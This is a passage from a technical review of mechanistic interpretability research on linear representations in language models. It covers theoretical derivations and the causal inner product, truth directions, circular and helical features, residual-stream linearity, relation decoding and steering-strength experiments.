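So the vector in brackets is perpendicular to $h(x)$ in every context. If the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector satisfies this, and the two differences are equal. If the log-odds of one pair are always a fixed multiple of the other's, the differences are parallel but may have different lengths. If the context vectors span only a subspace, the differences must agree only within that subspace.

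The assumption fails in real text. A sentence about chess changes the odds of "queen" against "king" but hardly affects those of "woman" against "man". A model that predicts both pairs well can't have exactly parallel differences, so we should expect them to be roughly parallel at most.

### What gradient descent adds

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, replace real text with a simple random process about which they can prove theorems. They assume the following:

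- Every concept is binary, and concepts may depend on one another.
- Every combination of concept values has its own token, so each concept has pairs of tokens that differ in nothing else.
- A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. The context influences the next token only through the concepts it fixes.
- The model has a free vector for every context and every token. It therefore contains no attention, no MLP and no layers.

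Their first theorem is a version of the log-odds argument. Suppose the model's log-odds for a concept equal its overall log-odds for that concept in every context that leaves the concept open. Then the token differences for the concept are parallel, at least within the span of those contexts' vectors. A model that has learned the right probabilities meets this condition if the concepts are independent.

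The theorem leaves out contexts that already determine the concept's value, such as one that has established that the monarch is a woman. In these contexts, the wrong word has probability zero under the random process, so the correct log-odds are infinite and no finite vectors can produce them.

Jiang and colleagues cover these contexts with a property of gradient descent, the training method that repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let $w_1$ be the vector of a context that fixes the concept as female, $w_0$ the vector of one that fixes it as male, and $\Delta$ the difference $u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}}$. Driving the wrong word's probability towards zero means making $\Delta^\top w_1$ large and positive and $\Delta^\top w_0$ large and negative. In simplified form, training minimises

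$$L(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta^\top w_1} + e^{\Delta^\top w_0}$$

This is a two-class classification problem. Gradient descent on such a loss is known to keep lengthening $\Delta$ and to turn it towards the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. That direction depends only on $w_0$ and $w_1$, so the differences for "queen" and "king", "woman" and "man", and every other such pair all turn towards it.

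A two-dimensional case shows how this happens. Take $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_0 = (0, -1)$, so the loss for $\Delta = (a, b)$ is $e^{-a} + e^{-b}$. If the steps are very small, each coordinate grows at a rate equal to its own exponential term, which gives $a(t) = \ln(t + e^{a(0)})$ and the same formula for $b$. If one pair's difference starts at $(3, 0)$ and another's at $(0, 3)$, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.43 at $t = 1$ and 0.98 at $t = 20$, and it tends to 1.

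The theorem describes the limit of infinite training on this subproblem, with the context vectors held fixed. Jiang and colleagues prove that when the context vectors are trained too, they also align with the token differences, if all the vectors start orthogonal to one another and equal in length. Random high-dimensional vectors come close to meeting this condition.

Their simulations suggest that these restrictions matter less than they might seem to. They generated random dependencies among three to seven concepts, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, so the log-odds did not have to match. The average cosine similarity ranged from 0.972 to 0.997 between token differences for the same concept, and from 0.973 to 0.990 between token and context differences. They found a weaker version of the same pattern in Meta's language model LLaMA-2 7B. The difference between French and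 Spanish contexts aligned better with token differences for French and Spanish, and for similar language pairs, than with those for unrelated concepts.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that each combination of concepts has its own token. They derive

$$h(x) \approx A\,\big[\log p(c_i \mid x)\big]_i + b$$

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination $c_i$ of concept values given the context. The approximation requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts, and that the tokens used in the proof imply nearly the same things about the concepts. The second requirement is awkward, because the entries of $A$ come from those same differences between tokens. A small error is reassuring only if it is also small compared with what $A$ contributes.

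### The causal inner product

Angles, unlike parallelism, depend on the choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix $T$, replacing every $u_y$ with $T u_y$ and every $h(x)$ with $(T^{-1})^\top h(x)$ leaves all the probabilities the same. The next-token loss depends only on those probabilities, so it can't single out one set of angles as correct. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that the ordinary dot product of two concept directions need not mean anything. The subspace, measurement and intervention forms described earlier come from the same paper.

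"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. If such an inner product exists, and there are enough separable concepts to span the space, it maps the direction a probe uses to measure a concept to that concept's steering vector.

To estimate it, they assume that a random word's value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any causally separable concept. For example, learning that a word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products with $d$ free parameters. Park and colleagues have no principle for picking one, so they take the simplest:

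$$\langle a, b \rangle_C = a^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, b$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The formula is equivalent to whitening the vectors and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening stretches and rotates the space until the unembedding vectors vary equally in all directions.

They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, most of them from a standard set of analogies. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether the omitted pair pointed the same way. The pairs aligned much better than random pairs of words did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part. The directions of most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, with larger inner products among the verb concepts and among the language pairs.

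The steering vectors also worked. Given the context "Long live the", the model ranked "king" first. Adding the male-to-female vector at a strength of 0.1 put "Queen" first, and at 0.4, "king" dropped out of the top five. In a similar test, the same vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king".

### How much the right angles prove

Golechha and colleagues object, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that whitening makes almost any concepts perpendicular. Suppose that there are no more tokens than dimensions. Put their vectors in the columns of an invertible matrix $U$ and, to keep the algebra short, ignore the subtraction of the mean. The whitened inner products between all tokens are then

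$$U^\top (U U^\top)^{-1} U = I$$

After whitening, every token's vector is perpendicular to every other, whatever $U$ was. For instance, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8 before whitening and 0 after. Invented concepts over such a vocabulary will therefore have the same geometry as real ones.

Real vocabularies have more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular. But random vectors in $d$ dimensions have cosine similarities with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 0.016 for $d = 4096$. We would therefore expect token vectors to be nearly perpendicular even without training.

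Golechha and colleagues support this with three controls. These are aimed mainly at a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extends the method to categories such as "animal". Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect them to point the opposite way. Categories of unrelated objects, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave the same geometry as animals, and so did a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

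Park and colleagues wrote to their critics that joy and sadness are causally separable, because some contexts should make both words more likely. On that view, the two should be perpendicular. This defends the emotion result but not the nonsense categories or the random matrix. A stricter control is a better answer to those, and Park and colleagues later compared their results on WordNet, a database of word meanings arranged in a hierarchy, with results for shuffled vectors.

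*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses a particularly strict shuffle. It samples small trees of related concepts from WordNet and permutes the vectors within each tree. This changes which vector is assigned to which position, but not the vectors themselves or the similarities between them. High dimension and whitening affect the original and shuffled trees equally, so they can't explain a difference between the two.

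The objection seems right about the angles between concept directions. Near-perpendicularity is poor evidence that two concepts can vary independently. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, concepts that depended on each other also ended up nearly perpendicular. The objection is weaker against the directions themselves. If random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, random word pairs shouldn't point the same way, so the agreement between the omitted pairs and their concept directions is harder to dismiss. The successful interventions also don't depend on perpendicularity alone.

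Whitening can still be useful without its causal interpretation. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent each vector with a few active features, found no meaningful features in an unwhitened unembedding matrix. This supports whitening the matrix before applying a sparse autoencoder, but it does not show that whitening recovers the causal structure of language.

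### The theory covers the last layer

None of these derivations extends to a vector $h_l(x)$ in an earlier layer, for which the log-odds are

$$F\big(h_l(x)\big)^\top (u_{\text{queen}} - u_{\text{king}})$$

where $F$ stands for the remaining layers (and, strictly, also depends on the vectors at earlier positions). Since $F$ is nonlinear, parallel differences after $F$ don't imply parallel differences before it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they don't address the activations of intermediate layers.

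Lee and colleagues cite evidence from the middle layers against this theory. Probes and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers and then get worse. Probes for places and dates stop improving about halfway through the network. But the clearest nonlinear representations most often turned up in the last layer, which is the one the theory covers.

These results don't contradict the theorems, which concern concepts that differences between output tokens can express. But citing the theorems to justify a linear probe at layer 15 relies on an unproved assumption. The training data may partly explain the results. One study found that linear maps from a subject to an object, such as from a country to its capital, appear when the two often occur together in the training text and fail when they rarely do.

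### How a truth direction can form

Whether a statement is true isn't a property of any one token, but several earlier studies found that a linear probe on a language model's activations can separate true statements from false ones across many subjects. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a transformer small enough to show one way this can arise.

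The training sequences have four tokens: a subject (such as "The capital city of France"), its attribute ("Paris"), a second subject and its attribute. In a proportion $\rho$ of sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. If the first statement is false, the second probably is too, so the model predicts the last token better if it detects whether the first pair matches. News articles show a weak version of this pattern. In an annotated collection, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

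A linear probe can fail to detect whether a subject and an attribute match. Suppose an attention head attends equally to the subject $x$ and the attribute $y$, so that its output is a sum $p(x) + q(y)$. If each attribute belongs to exactly one subject, the average output over all true pairs equals the average over all false pairs. A linear probe's average score depends only on the average output, so it is the same for both groups, and no linear probe can score every true pair above a threshold and every false pair below it.

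Normalisation removes the obstacle, and the four-dimensional example shows how. Let $A = (1,1,1,1)$ and $B = (-1,-1,1,1)$ serve as both subjects and attributes. The correct attribute of $A$ is $B$, and the correct attribute of $B$ is $A$. A head with equal attention weights copies whole vectors this time, so it returns the average of the pair:

| Pair | True? | Average | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
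| $A$, $B$ or $B$, $A$ | yes | $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 1.41, 1.41)$ |
| $A$, $A$ | no | $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ |
| $B$, $B$ | no | $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ | $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$ |

Before normalisation, the true case lies halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate it from both. Its vector is shorter than theirs because its first two coordinates cancel. RMSNorm divides it by 0.71 and the others by 1. The third coordinate becomes 1.41 for the true case and 1 for the false ones, so a threshold of 1.2 separates them.

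Ravfogel and colleagues prove the same contrast for their one-layer model. With the weight structure they observed after training, the output at the attribute has a linear separator for truth only if the model includes normalisation. The cancellation also directly increases the model's confidence in the second attribute after a true statement, because dividing a shorter vector by its smaller length makes the logits larger.

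They then trained a one-layer model with learned embeddings and attention on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with $\rho = 0.99$. It memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 batches, but the linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly only after about 7,500. The main component of each subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its attribute's, as with $A$ and $B$. A linear probe for truth applied before RMSNorm did no better than always choosing the more common answer. True and false cases became linearly separable only after RMSNorm was applied.

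The simplified theory predicts a truth direction even when all the training sequences are true, but none appeared in the fully trained model with $\rho = 1$. In small transformers with MLPs and two to nine layers, trained on natural-language facts, memorisation again came first and linear separation later.

In a large model, LLaMA3-8B, a linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. Putting two false statements rather than two true ones before a sentence made the correct final word about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct word more probable again. These results describe the model's behaviour but do not isolate normalisation as the mechanism, and an MLP could also compute whether a subject and an attribute match. Ravfogel and colleagues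 think it unlikely that a real language model uses exactly their mechanism.

### Circles, helices and rings

The features so far have at least been candidates for a single direction. Lee and colleagues also collect cases in which researchers found another shape:

| Shape | Feature and model | Rules out one direction? | Rules out a small linear subspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | days and months, in middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B | yes | no |
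| Helix or spiral | numbers in two-digit addition, in the last layer of GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B | for the last digit, not for size | no |
| Concentric rings | token position, in a recurrent network | yes | yes, if a linear function has to read it |

Modell and colleagues (2025) also found the circles that Engels and colleagues reported. The helices come from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), and the rings from Csordás and colleagues (2024). The last two columns follow from the geometry of idealised versions of these shapes, which real activations match only approximately.

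**Circles.** If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, a plane holds the feature, as noted earlier, but no single steering vector moves every day forward by one. On a circle of radius 1, with Monday at $(1, 0)$ and Tuesday at $(0.62, 0.78)$, the displacement from Monday to Tuesday is $(-0.38, 0.78)$. Adding it to Thursday, at $(-0.90, 0.43)$, gives $(-1.28, 1.22)$, which is well outside the circle, and the nearest day is still Thursday, not Friday.

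A rotation by 51.4 degrees does move every day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map. So moving by a fixed number of days is linear but not additive. If the number of days is itself a variable, as in "three days after Tuesday", even that fails, because adding two angles requires products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha \cos\beta - \sin\alpha \sin\beta$$

A linear probe can identify each day on the circle, but it cannot accurately recover the day's number from 0 to 6. Projecting onto Thursday's direction gives 1 for Thursday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Thursday, and the same method works for the other six days. The best linear readout of the day's number explains only 66% of the variance, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are six apart. The circle therefore passes the formation test of Lee and colleagues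 for seven categories, but passes it for an ordered scale only if the tolerance is very generous.

**Helices.** A number $n$ on a simple helix, with one turn for every ten numbers, has the coordinates

$$\big(\,n/10,\;\; \cos(2\pi n/10),\;\; \sin(2\pi n/10)\,\big)$$

The first coordinate is a linear representation of the number's size, and the other two store its last digit as a point on a circle. Adding 10 always moves the vector by $(1, 0, 0)$, but the effect of adding 1 depends on the starting number. The step from 0 to 1 is $(0.1, -0.19, 0.59)$, and the step from 5 to 6 is $(0.1, 0.19, -0.59)$. So on this helix a steering vector could reliably change the tens digit but not the units digit.

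A **representation manifold** is the curve or surface that a feature's values trace out in the activations. It can be a circle or a helix, or it can bend through many more dimensions. Any seven points fit in a six-dimensional flat space, so finding that a curve lies in some subspace is less informative when the subspace is larger.

Extra dimensions make more labels linearly accessible. If the seven days lie on a curve that also includes the sine and cosine of twice the angle, a linear readout of the day's number explains 87% of the variance. Adding the sine and cosine of three times the angle raises this to 100%. Neither curve has a single vector that moves every day to the next, so a perfect linear probe for the day's number would not imply that steering by addition works.

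Csordás and colleagues studied a GRU, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and updates a single vector instead of using attention. Lee and colleagues describe the GRU's code for token position as concentric, or onion-like. In the simplest version, tokens at one position lie on a circle of radius 1 and tokens at another lie on a circle of radius 2, in the same plane and around the same centre.

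No linear probe can separate these rings because every point on the inner ring lies on a straight line between two points on the outer ring. Probes failed on the pentagon for the same reason. Looking for a smaller subspace doesn't help either, because the information is only in the length of the vector in the plane, which isn't a linear function of its coordinates. This is a stronger counterexample than the circle, where linear probes on the plane can pick out each value.

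In a transformer, however, normalisation makes a pure length code hard to maintain. If the residual stream contained only the two rings, RMSNorm would give them the same radius, and the next block couldn't distinguish them. If the stream also had a constant component $c$, RMSNorm would turn it into $c / r(x)$, which is larger for the inner ring. Position would then be readable along the direction of that component, as truth is in the example of $A$ and $B$. This may partly explain why the survey's concentric example comes from a GRU rather than a transformer, although the two differ in many other ways.

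## Additive updates to the residual stream and how far they make its behaviour linear

How a network stores a feature doesn't determine how its later layers respond when the feature changes. Each block only adds its output to the residual stream, but that doesn't make the response linear. People often expect a linear response because the additions seem to leave what is already in the stream unchanged.

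### What adding a vector does to later layers

Let $x^{(0)}$ be the embedding at one position and $h^{(k)}$ the output of the $k$-th block there, counting attention and MLP blocks together. After $n$ blocks the stream holds

$$x^{(n)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} h^{(k)}$$

This is exact. John Hewitt, in a note called *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is supposed to be linear *in*. It is certainly linear in the block outputs, since it is their sum. But researchers who steer a model don't edit the list of block outputs. They add a vector $v$ to the stream after some block $m$ and let the rest of the network run. If the later outputs stayed the same, the final vector would change by exactly $v$. They don't stay the same, because every later block now reads a stream that contains $v$. The final change is

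$$v + \sum_{k=m+1}^{n} \big(h'^{(k)} - h^{(k)}\big)$$

where $h'^{(k)}$ is the output of block $k$ after the edit. Each term depends on $v$, on what was in the stream before, and on how the blocks in between reacted. Hewitt concludes that the change is neither $v$ nor any simple function of $v$. He blames mainly the MLPs and normalisation, and to a lesser extent attention, which also draws on other positions.

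Adding $v$ to the residual stream would generally not change its final value by exactly $v$, even if every block were linear. A block that adds $h = Mx$ to the stream turns a change of $v$ into $(I + M)v$, and each later block multiplies the result by another matrix. When the blocks are nonlinear, the final change also depends on the value of the stream before $v$ was added.

The attention head from the four-dimensional example shows both effects. Its output is $\tanh(q)$ times a fixed column $c$. Let $w$ be a vector that raises $q$ by 1 when added at the query position, ignoring normalisation there. If $q$ starts at 0, adding $w$ changes the stream after the head by $w + 0.762c$. If $q$ starts at 1, the same edit changes it by $w + 0.202c$. Adding $2w$ from $q = 0$ changes it by $2w + 0.964c$, whereas twice the first change would be about $2w + 1.52c$.

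Hewitt then points out that the kind of linearity that does hold, in which the last vector is a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, doesn't depend on residual connections. In a plain feed-forward network, each layer's output replaces the previous one, but the last vector is still a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the others. If being such a sum made a network linear in any useful sense, every neural network would be linear.

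He also rejects the weaker claim that each block at least "reads" and "writes" linearly. An MLP begins with a matrix multiplication, but that does not make the whole function any more linear. His argument about writing is slightly too general. He includes a normalisation step at the MLP's output, which makes the output nonlinear even in the activations of the MLP's own neurons. This is correct for models such as Gemma 3, which normalise after their blocks as well as before. In the standard pre-norm design, $W_{\text{out}}$ multiplies the neurons' activations and the product is added directly to the stream, so the write is linear in those activations, though not in the block's input.

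Experiments with injected vectors support the main argument. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) tracks a steering vector $v$ through the layers after its injection by projecting the difference between the edited and unedited streams onto $v$. This projection would stay constant if the later blocks ignored $v$, but it decayed exponentially, and the cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1. Growth in the stream's norm with depth could explain the rise in cosine similarity, but not the shrinking projection. Where blocks only add to the stream, a shrinking projection means that the injection changed later blocks' outputs in the direction opposite to $v$.

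### What additivity is good for

The circuits tradition, which began with work like that of Elhage and colleagues, can accept all this, because its central use of the sum doesn't need a linear response. Take the dot product of the final vector with a token's unembedding vector $u$:

$$u^\top x^{(n)} = u^\top x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{n} u^\top h^{(k)}$$

As before, this splits the token's logit into one contribution per block, up to a shared normalisation scale. The split is correct for a run that has already happened. Hewitt is right that a feed-forward network without residual connections is also a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, but all the weight falls on the last layer, so splitting its logit this way is uninformative.

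Residual connections also change the Jacobian. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write the Jacobian of a block together with its residual connection as $I + J$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the block alone. For two blocks in a row,

$$(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2 J_1$$

Each of the four terms describes one route a small change can take: past both blocks, through only the first, through only the second, or through both. Without residual connections, only $J_2 J_1$ remains. Researchers can measure each route separately, but the measurements are valid only near the input where they computed the Jacobians.

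If the attention weights are held fixed, one head's contribution to the Jacobian from an earlier position to a later one is the attention weight times the OV matrix. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a cruder approximation that drops the OV matrices and keeps only a total of attention weights for each token. Over 16 models from 6 families, this total agreed at 0.861 with a gradient-based map of each token's influence on the next-token prediction, compared with 0.772 between one model's influence map and the consensus of the other models' maps.

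However, a block's direct contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose an earlier block writes the vector $w$ from the example, which raises $q$ from 0 to 1, and $w$ is perpendicular to $u$. The earlier block's direct contribution to the logit is then zero, and the head's output of 0.762 is attributed entirely to the head. But without the earlier block, the head would have output 0. Measuring this effect requires an intervention, and predicting it without running the model requires knowing how linear the head's response is.

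### Linearity scores between layers

One way to find out is to fit a matrix that predicts each layer's activations from the previous layer's. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, did this for models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. They put the activations at two consecutive layers into matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per token, centred them, scaled each to total length 1, and computed

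$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \lVert XA - Y \rVert^2$$

The scores were around 0.99 but dropped significantly when Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the previous layer's activations and scored only what the layer had added. They attribute the difference to each layer's contribution being small compared with the stream.

The first score, which includes the residual term, can be close to 1 even when no linear function of the stream predicts any of the layer's output. Suppose this is the case and the output is a tenth as long as the stream. The score without the residual term is then 0. With the residual term, the best matrix copies the stream and leaves $0.01/1.01$ of the variance unexplained, so the score is 0.99.

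They also found that they could delete a few of the most linear layers with little loss in performance. This doesn't show that the layers are linear, because deleting a layer that adds very little should do little harm whether or not it is linear. Replacing the layers with matrices hurt performance less than deleting them, but the replacements also received extra training. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same score to text and image tokens in multimodal models, and also scores the layers without the residual term.

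Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, leaves the residual term out from the start and looks at one MLP at a time. He computes the affine map that best predicts the MLP's output from its input, and reports the share of the output's variance that it explains on held-out text. These are the results for the twelve MLPs of three small models:

| MLP | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
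|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, so the architecture can't explain why their profiles differ. Replacing the second MLP with its best affine approximation raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. The measurement is easy to get wrong. When Whipp trained the affine map for GPT-2's second MLP by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, the map explained only about 25% of the variance, while the exact solution explained 95%. These results come from one independent researcher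 and small models, so it would be rash to assume the same range for large ones.

A regression that fits a block's output perfectly on ordinary text can still mispredict how the block responds to an edit. If two coordinates are always equal in the data, regression can't identify which of them the block uses, so its prediction may be wrong when a steering vector changes only one of them.

### Linear maps for relations

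Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested linearity across many layers at once, but for one narrow task at a time. Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let $s$ be the vector at the last token of "Davis" in a middle layer, and $o$ the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some nonlinear function $o = F(s)$. Near one subject $s_i$, the Jacobian $J_i$ gives the approximation

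$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i (s - s_i)$$

They averaged this over eight subjects of the same relation, which gives a single affine map:

$$o \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{8}\sum_i \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the plain first-order approximation. It has to work for new subjects, which is far more demanding than holding for tiny changes around the input where the Jacobian was computed.

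The dataset contained 47 relations, and the main model was GPT-J (6 billion parameters). For 48% of the relations, the map predicted the same next token as the full model for most subjects. For the relation between a company and its CEO, no linear method matched the model more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. So the model can store facts and retrieve them in a way that no single matrix captures.

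Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the model uses what the maps describe. They inverted $W$ approximately to find the change in $s$ that should change the output from "trumpet" to "guitar", made that change, and ran the model. Edits tended to succeed for relations with accurate maps (correlation 0.84). How well a map worked also depended on the layer. For the sport that an athlete plays, the map worked from layer 7 to layer 17, after which its accuracy dropped sharply, perhaps because later layers overwrite information about the subject with information about the next word.

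These linear maps get the direction of the response roughly right but its size wrong. The averaged Jacobian consistently underestimated how much $o$ changes, so the paper multiplies it by a factor $\beta$, set to 2.25 for edits in GPT-J. The paper attributes the underestimate to layer normalisation, which prevents changes in a vector's length from passing through.

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) links whether a relation has such a map to how often its subjects and objects occur together in the training data, which it measures for three models. Across factual relations, this count correlated at 0.82 with the success rate of the edits, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subjects alone and 0.59 for that of the objects alone. Success rates were reliably above 90% once the average pair had occurred together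 about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, early checkpoints followed the same pattern as finished ones.

The thresholds are not strict requirements, since some rarer relations also had good maps. Nobody altered the training data to see whether the maps would change. A model can also know a relation without having a linear map for it. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Those stars and constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average. Lee and colleagues list the study by Merullo and colleagues as the only empirical analysis of when linear representations hold, rather than another example or counterexample.

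Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, suggest that a relation looks linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. They found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% agreement for countries' capitals down to 7.5% for people's fathers. They then averaged Jacobians under the neutral prompt "… is known for", applied the result to each subject, and checked how highly it ranked the model's eventual answer. This ranking used no information about the relation, yet across 28 relations it correlated at 0.74 with how well the relation's own map worked. This explanation would fit the frequency result if frequent pairing makes an answer prominent, though neither study shows this.

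Some of the high scores also overstate how well the maps work. The tests compare only the first token of the answer, and when the model was asked which university a person attended, that token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that ignored the person and always predicted "University" would score 59%. Rohweder and colleagues also note that they chose $\beta$ and the layer using the same subjects that they scored, which inflates the scores.

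### How large a change can be before proportion fails

The most direct test is to perturb the stream by increasing amounts and see when the response stops growing in proportion. The result depends partly on whether the response is measured in log-odds or probability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) uses a simplified model in which adding $\alpha v$ shifts the logits by an amount proportional to $\alpha$, so the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$ but their probabilities do not. If each unit of $\alpha$ adds 1 to the log-odds of an answer that starts at 1%, its probability is 2.7% after one unit, 36% after four and 80% after six. Probabilities can therefore follow a curve even when the response is linear up to the final softmax.

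When a token's embedding changes very slightly, the response inside the network is nearly proportional to the size of the change. Jaca and colleagues perturbed a token's embedding in a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and measured how far the activations in the middle layers moved. The distance grew as the perturbation's size to the power $0.993 \pm 0.007$, where exact proportionality would give 1. Below a certain perturbation size, the distance stopped shrinking because the model's 16-bit arithmetic rounds off smaller changes.

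Generated text responds much less smoothly to perturbations. In about 90% of the comparisons, the perturbed and unperturbed runs produced identical tokens for a while, until one token differed and the two texts quickly diverged.

Some larger changes stay close to the first-order prediction too:

- *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports on shrinking one token's vector by a fraction $\varepsilon$ at one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Among the positions and blocks where this mattered most, the median drop in the answer's log-probability stayed within about 10% of the prediction. The test used only eight worked maths problems, and a median can hide large individual errors.
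- *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports on patching, which replaces a whole activation vector with the vector from another input. The first-order estimate differed from the true effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model. Gemma-2-9B was the main exception. It passes its final logits through a scaled $\tanh$ that limits their size, and the approximation was less accurate there.

First-order estimates aren't always this accurate. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses modified gradients to estimate the effect of changing single neurons, and cites evidence that raw gradients predict patching effects less well.

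The clearest departures from a proportional response come from perturbing early layers. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) described regions within which a model's outputs stay very similar. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where such a plateau ends. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. It hardly moved at small angles, but the response rose steeply at larger ones. These edits are large compared with those in the embedding experiment. A 20-degree rotation, enough to change the gender of a character in Gemma-2-9B's text, moves the vector by 35% of its length.

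A plateau is consistent with a near-proportional response to tiny perturbations, because a smooth function can be nearly linear with a very shallow slope for small changes and steepen later. The Jacobian then underestimates the effect of a large edit. In the $\tanh$ example it overestimates the effect: starting from $q = 0$, it predicts a change of 2 for an edit of size 2, but the true change is 0.964. So no single factor can correct the linear approximation in general, although one like $\beta$ may help within a single task.

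Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim were mainly interested in whether the plateau has a different width in different directions. They compared pairs of candidate feature directions, such as wealth and gender, with mixtures of the two. If $a$ and $b$ are the perturbation's components along the two directions, each divided by the amount that ends the plateau on its own, they model the plateau's edge as

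$$|a|^p + |b|^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$ the edge of the plateau is a circle in these units, so an even mixture of two directions ends the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. With $p > 2$ the mixture has to be larger, though only by about 5% at $p = 2.3$. The median $p$ was 2.30 for directions built from contrasting prompts, and close to 2 for random directions and for principal components. The result for contrasting prompts held in six models.

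They interpret this as a sign of error correction, in which the network damps the small accidental overlaps between features in superposition but still responds to a real feature. They say the plateaus could also reflect general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards typical ones. In either case, the combined effect of two steering vectors may not equal the sum of their separate effects. In preliminary searches for the directions with the largest $p$, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone doesn't identify a feature.

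## How softmax attention departs from a linear map

If we take the normalised vectors as given, softmax is the only step in an attention head that is neither linear nor bilinear. It converts attention scores into attention weights, so it determines how much of a change in a feature reaches the head's output.

### From features to scores

Suppose each normalised vector is a sum of features, where feature $m$ has direction $g_m$ and value $z_{im}$ at position $i$. Substituting these sums into the formula for the attention score gives one term for every pair of features:

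$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} z_{im}\, G_{mn}\, z_{jn}, \qquad G_{mn} = \frac{g_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

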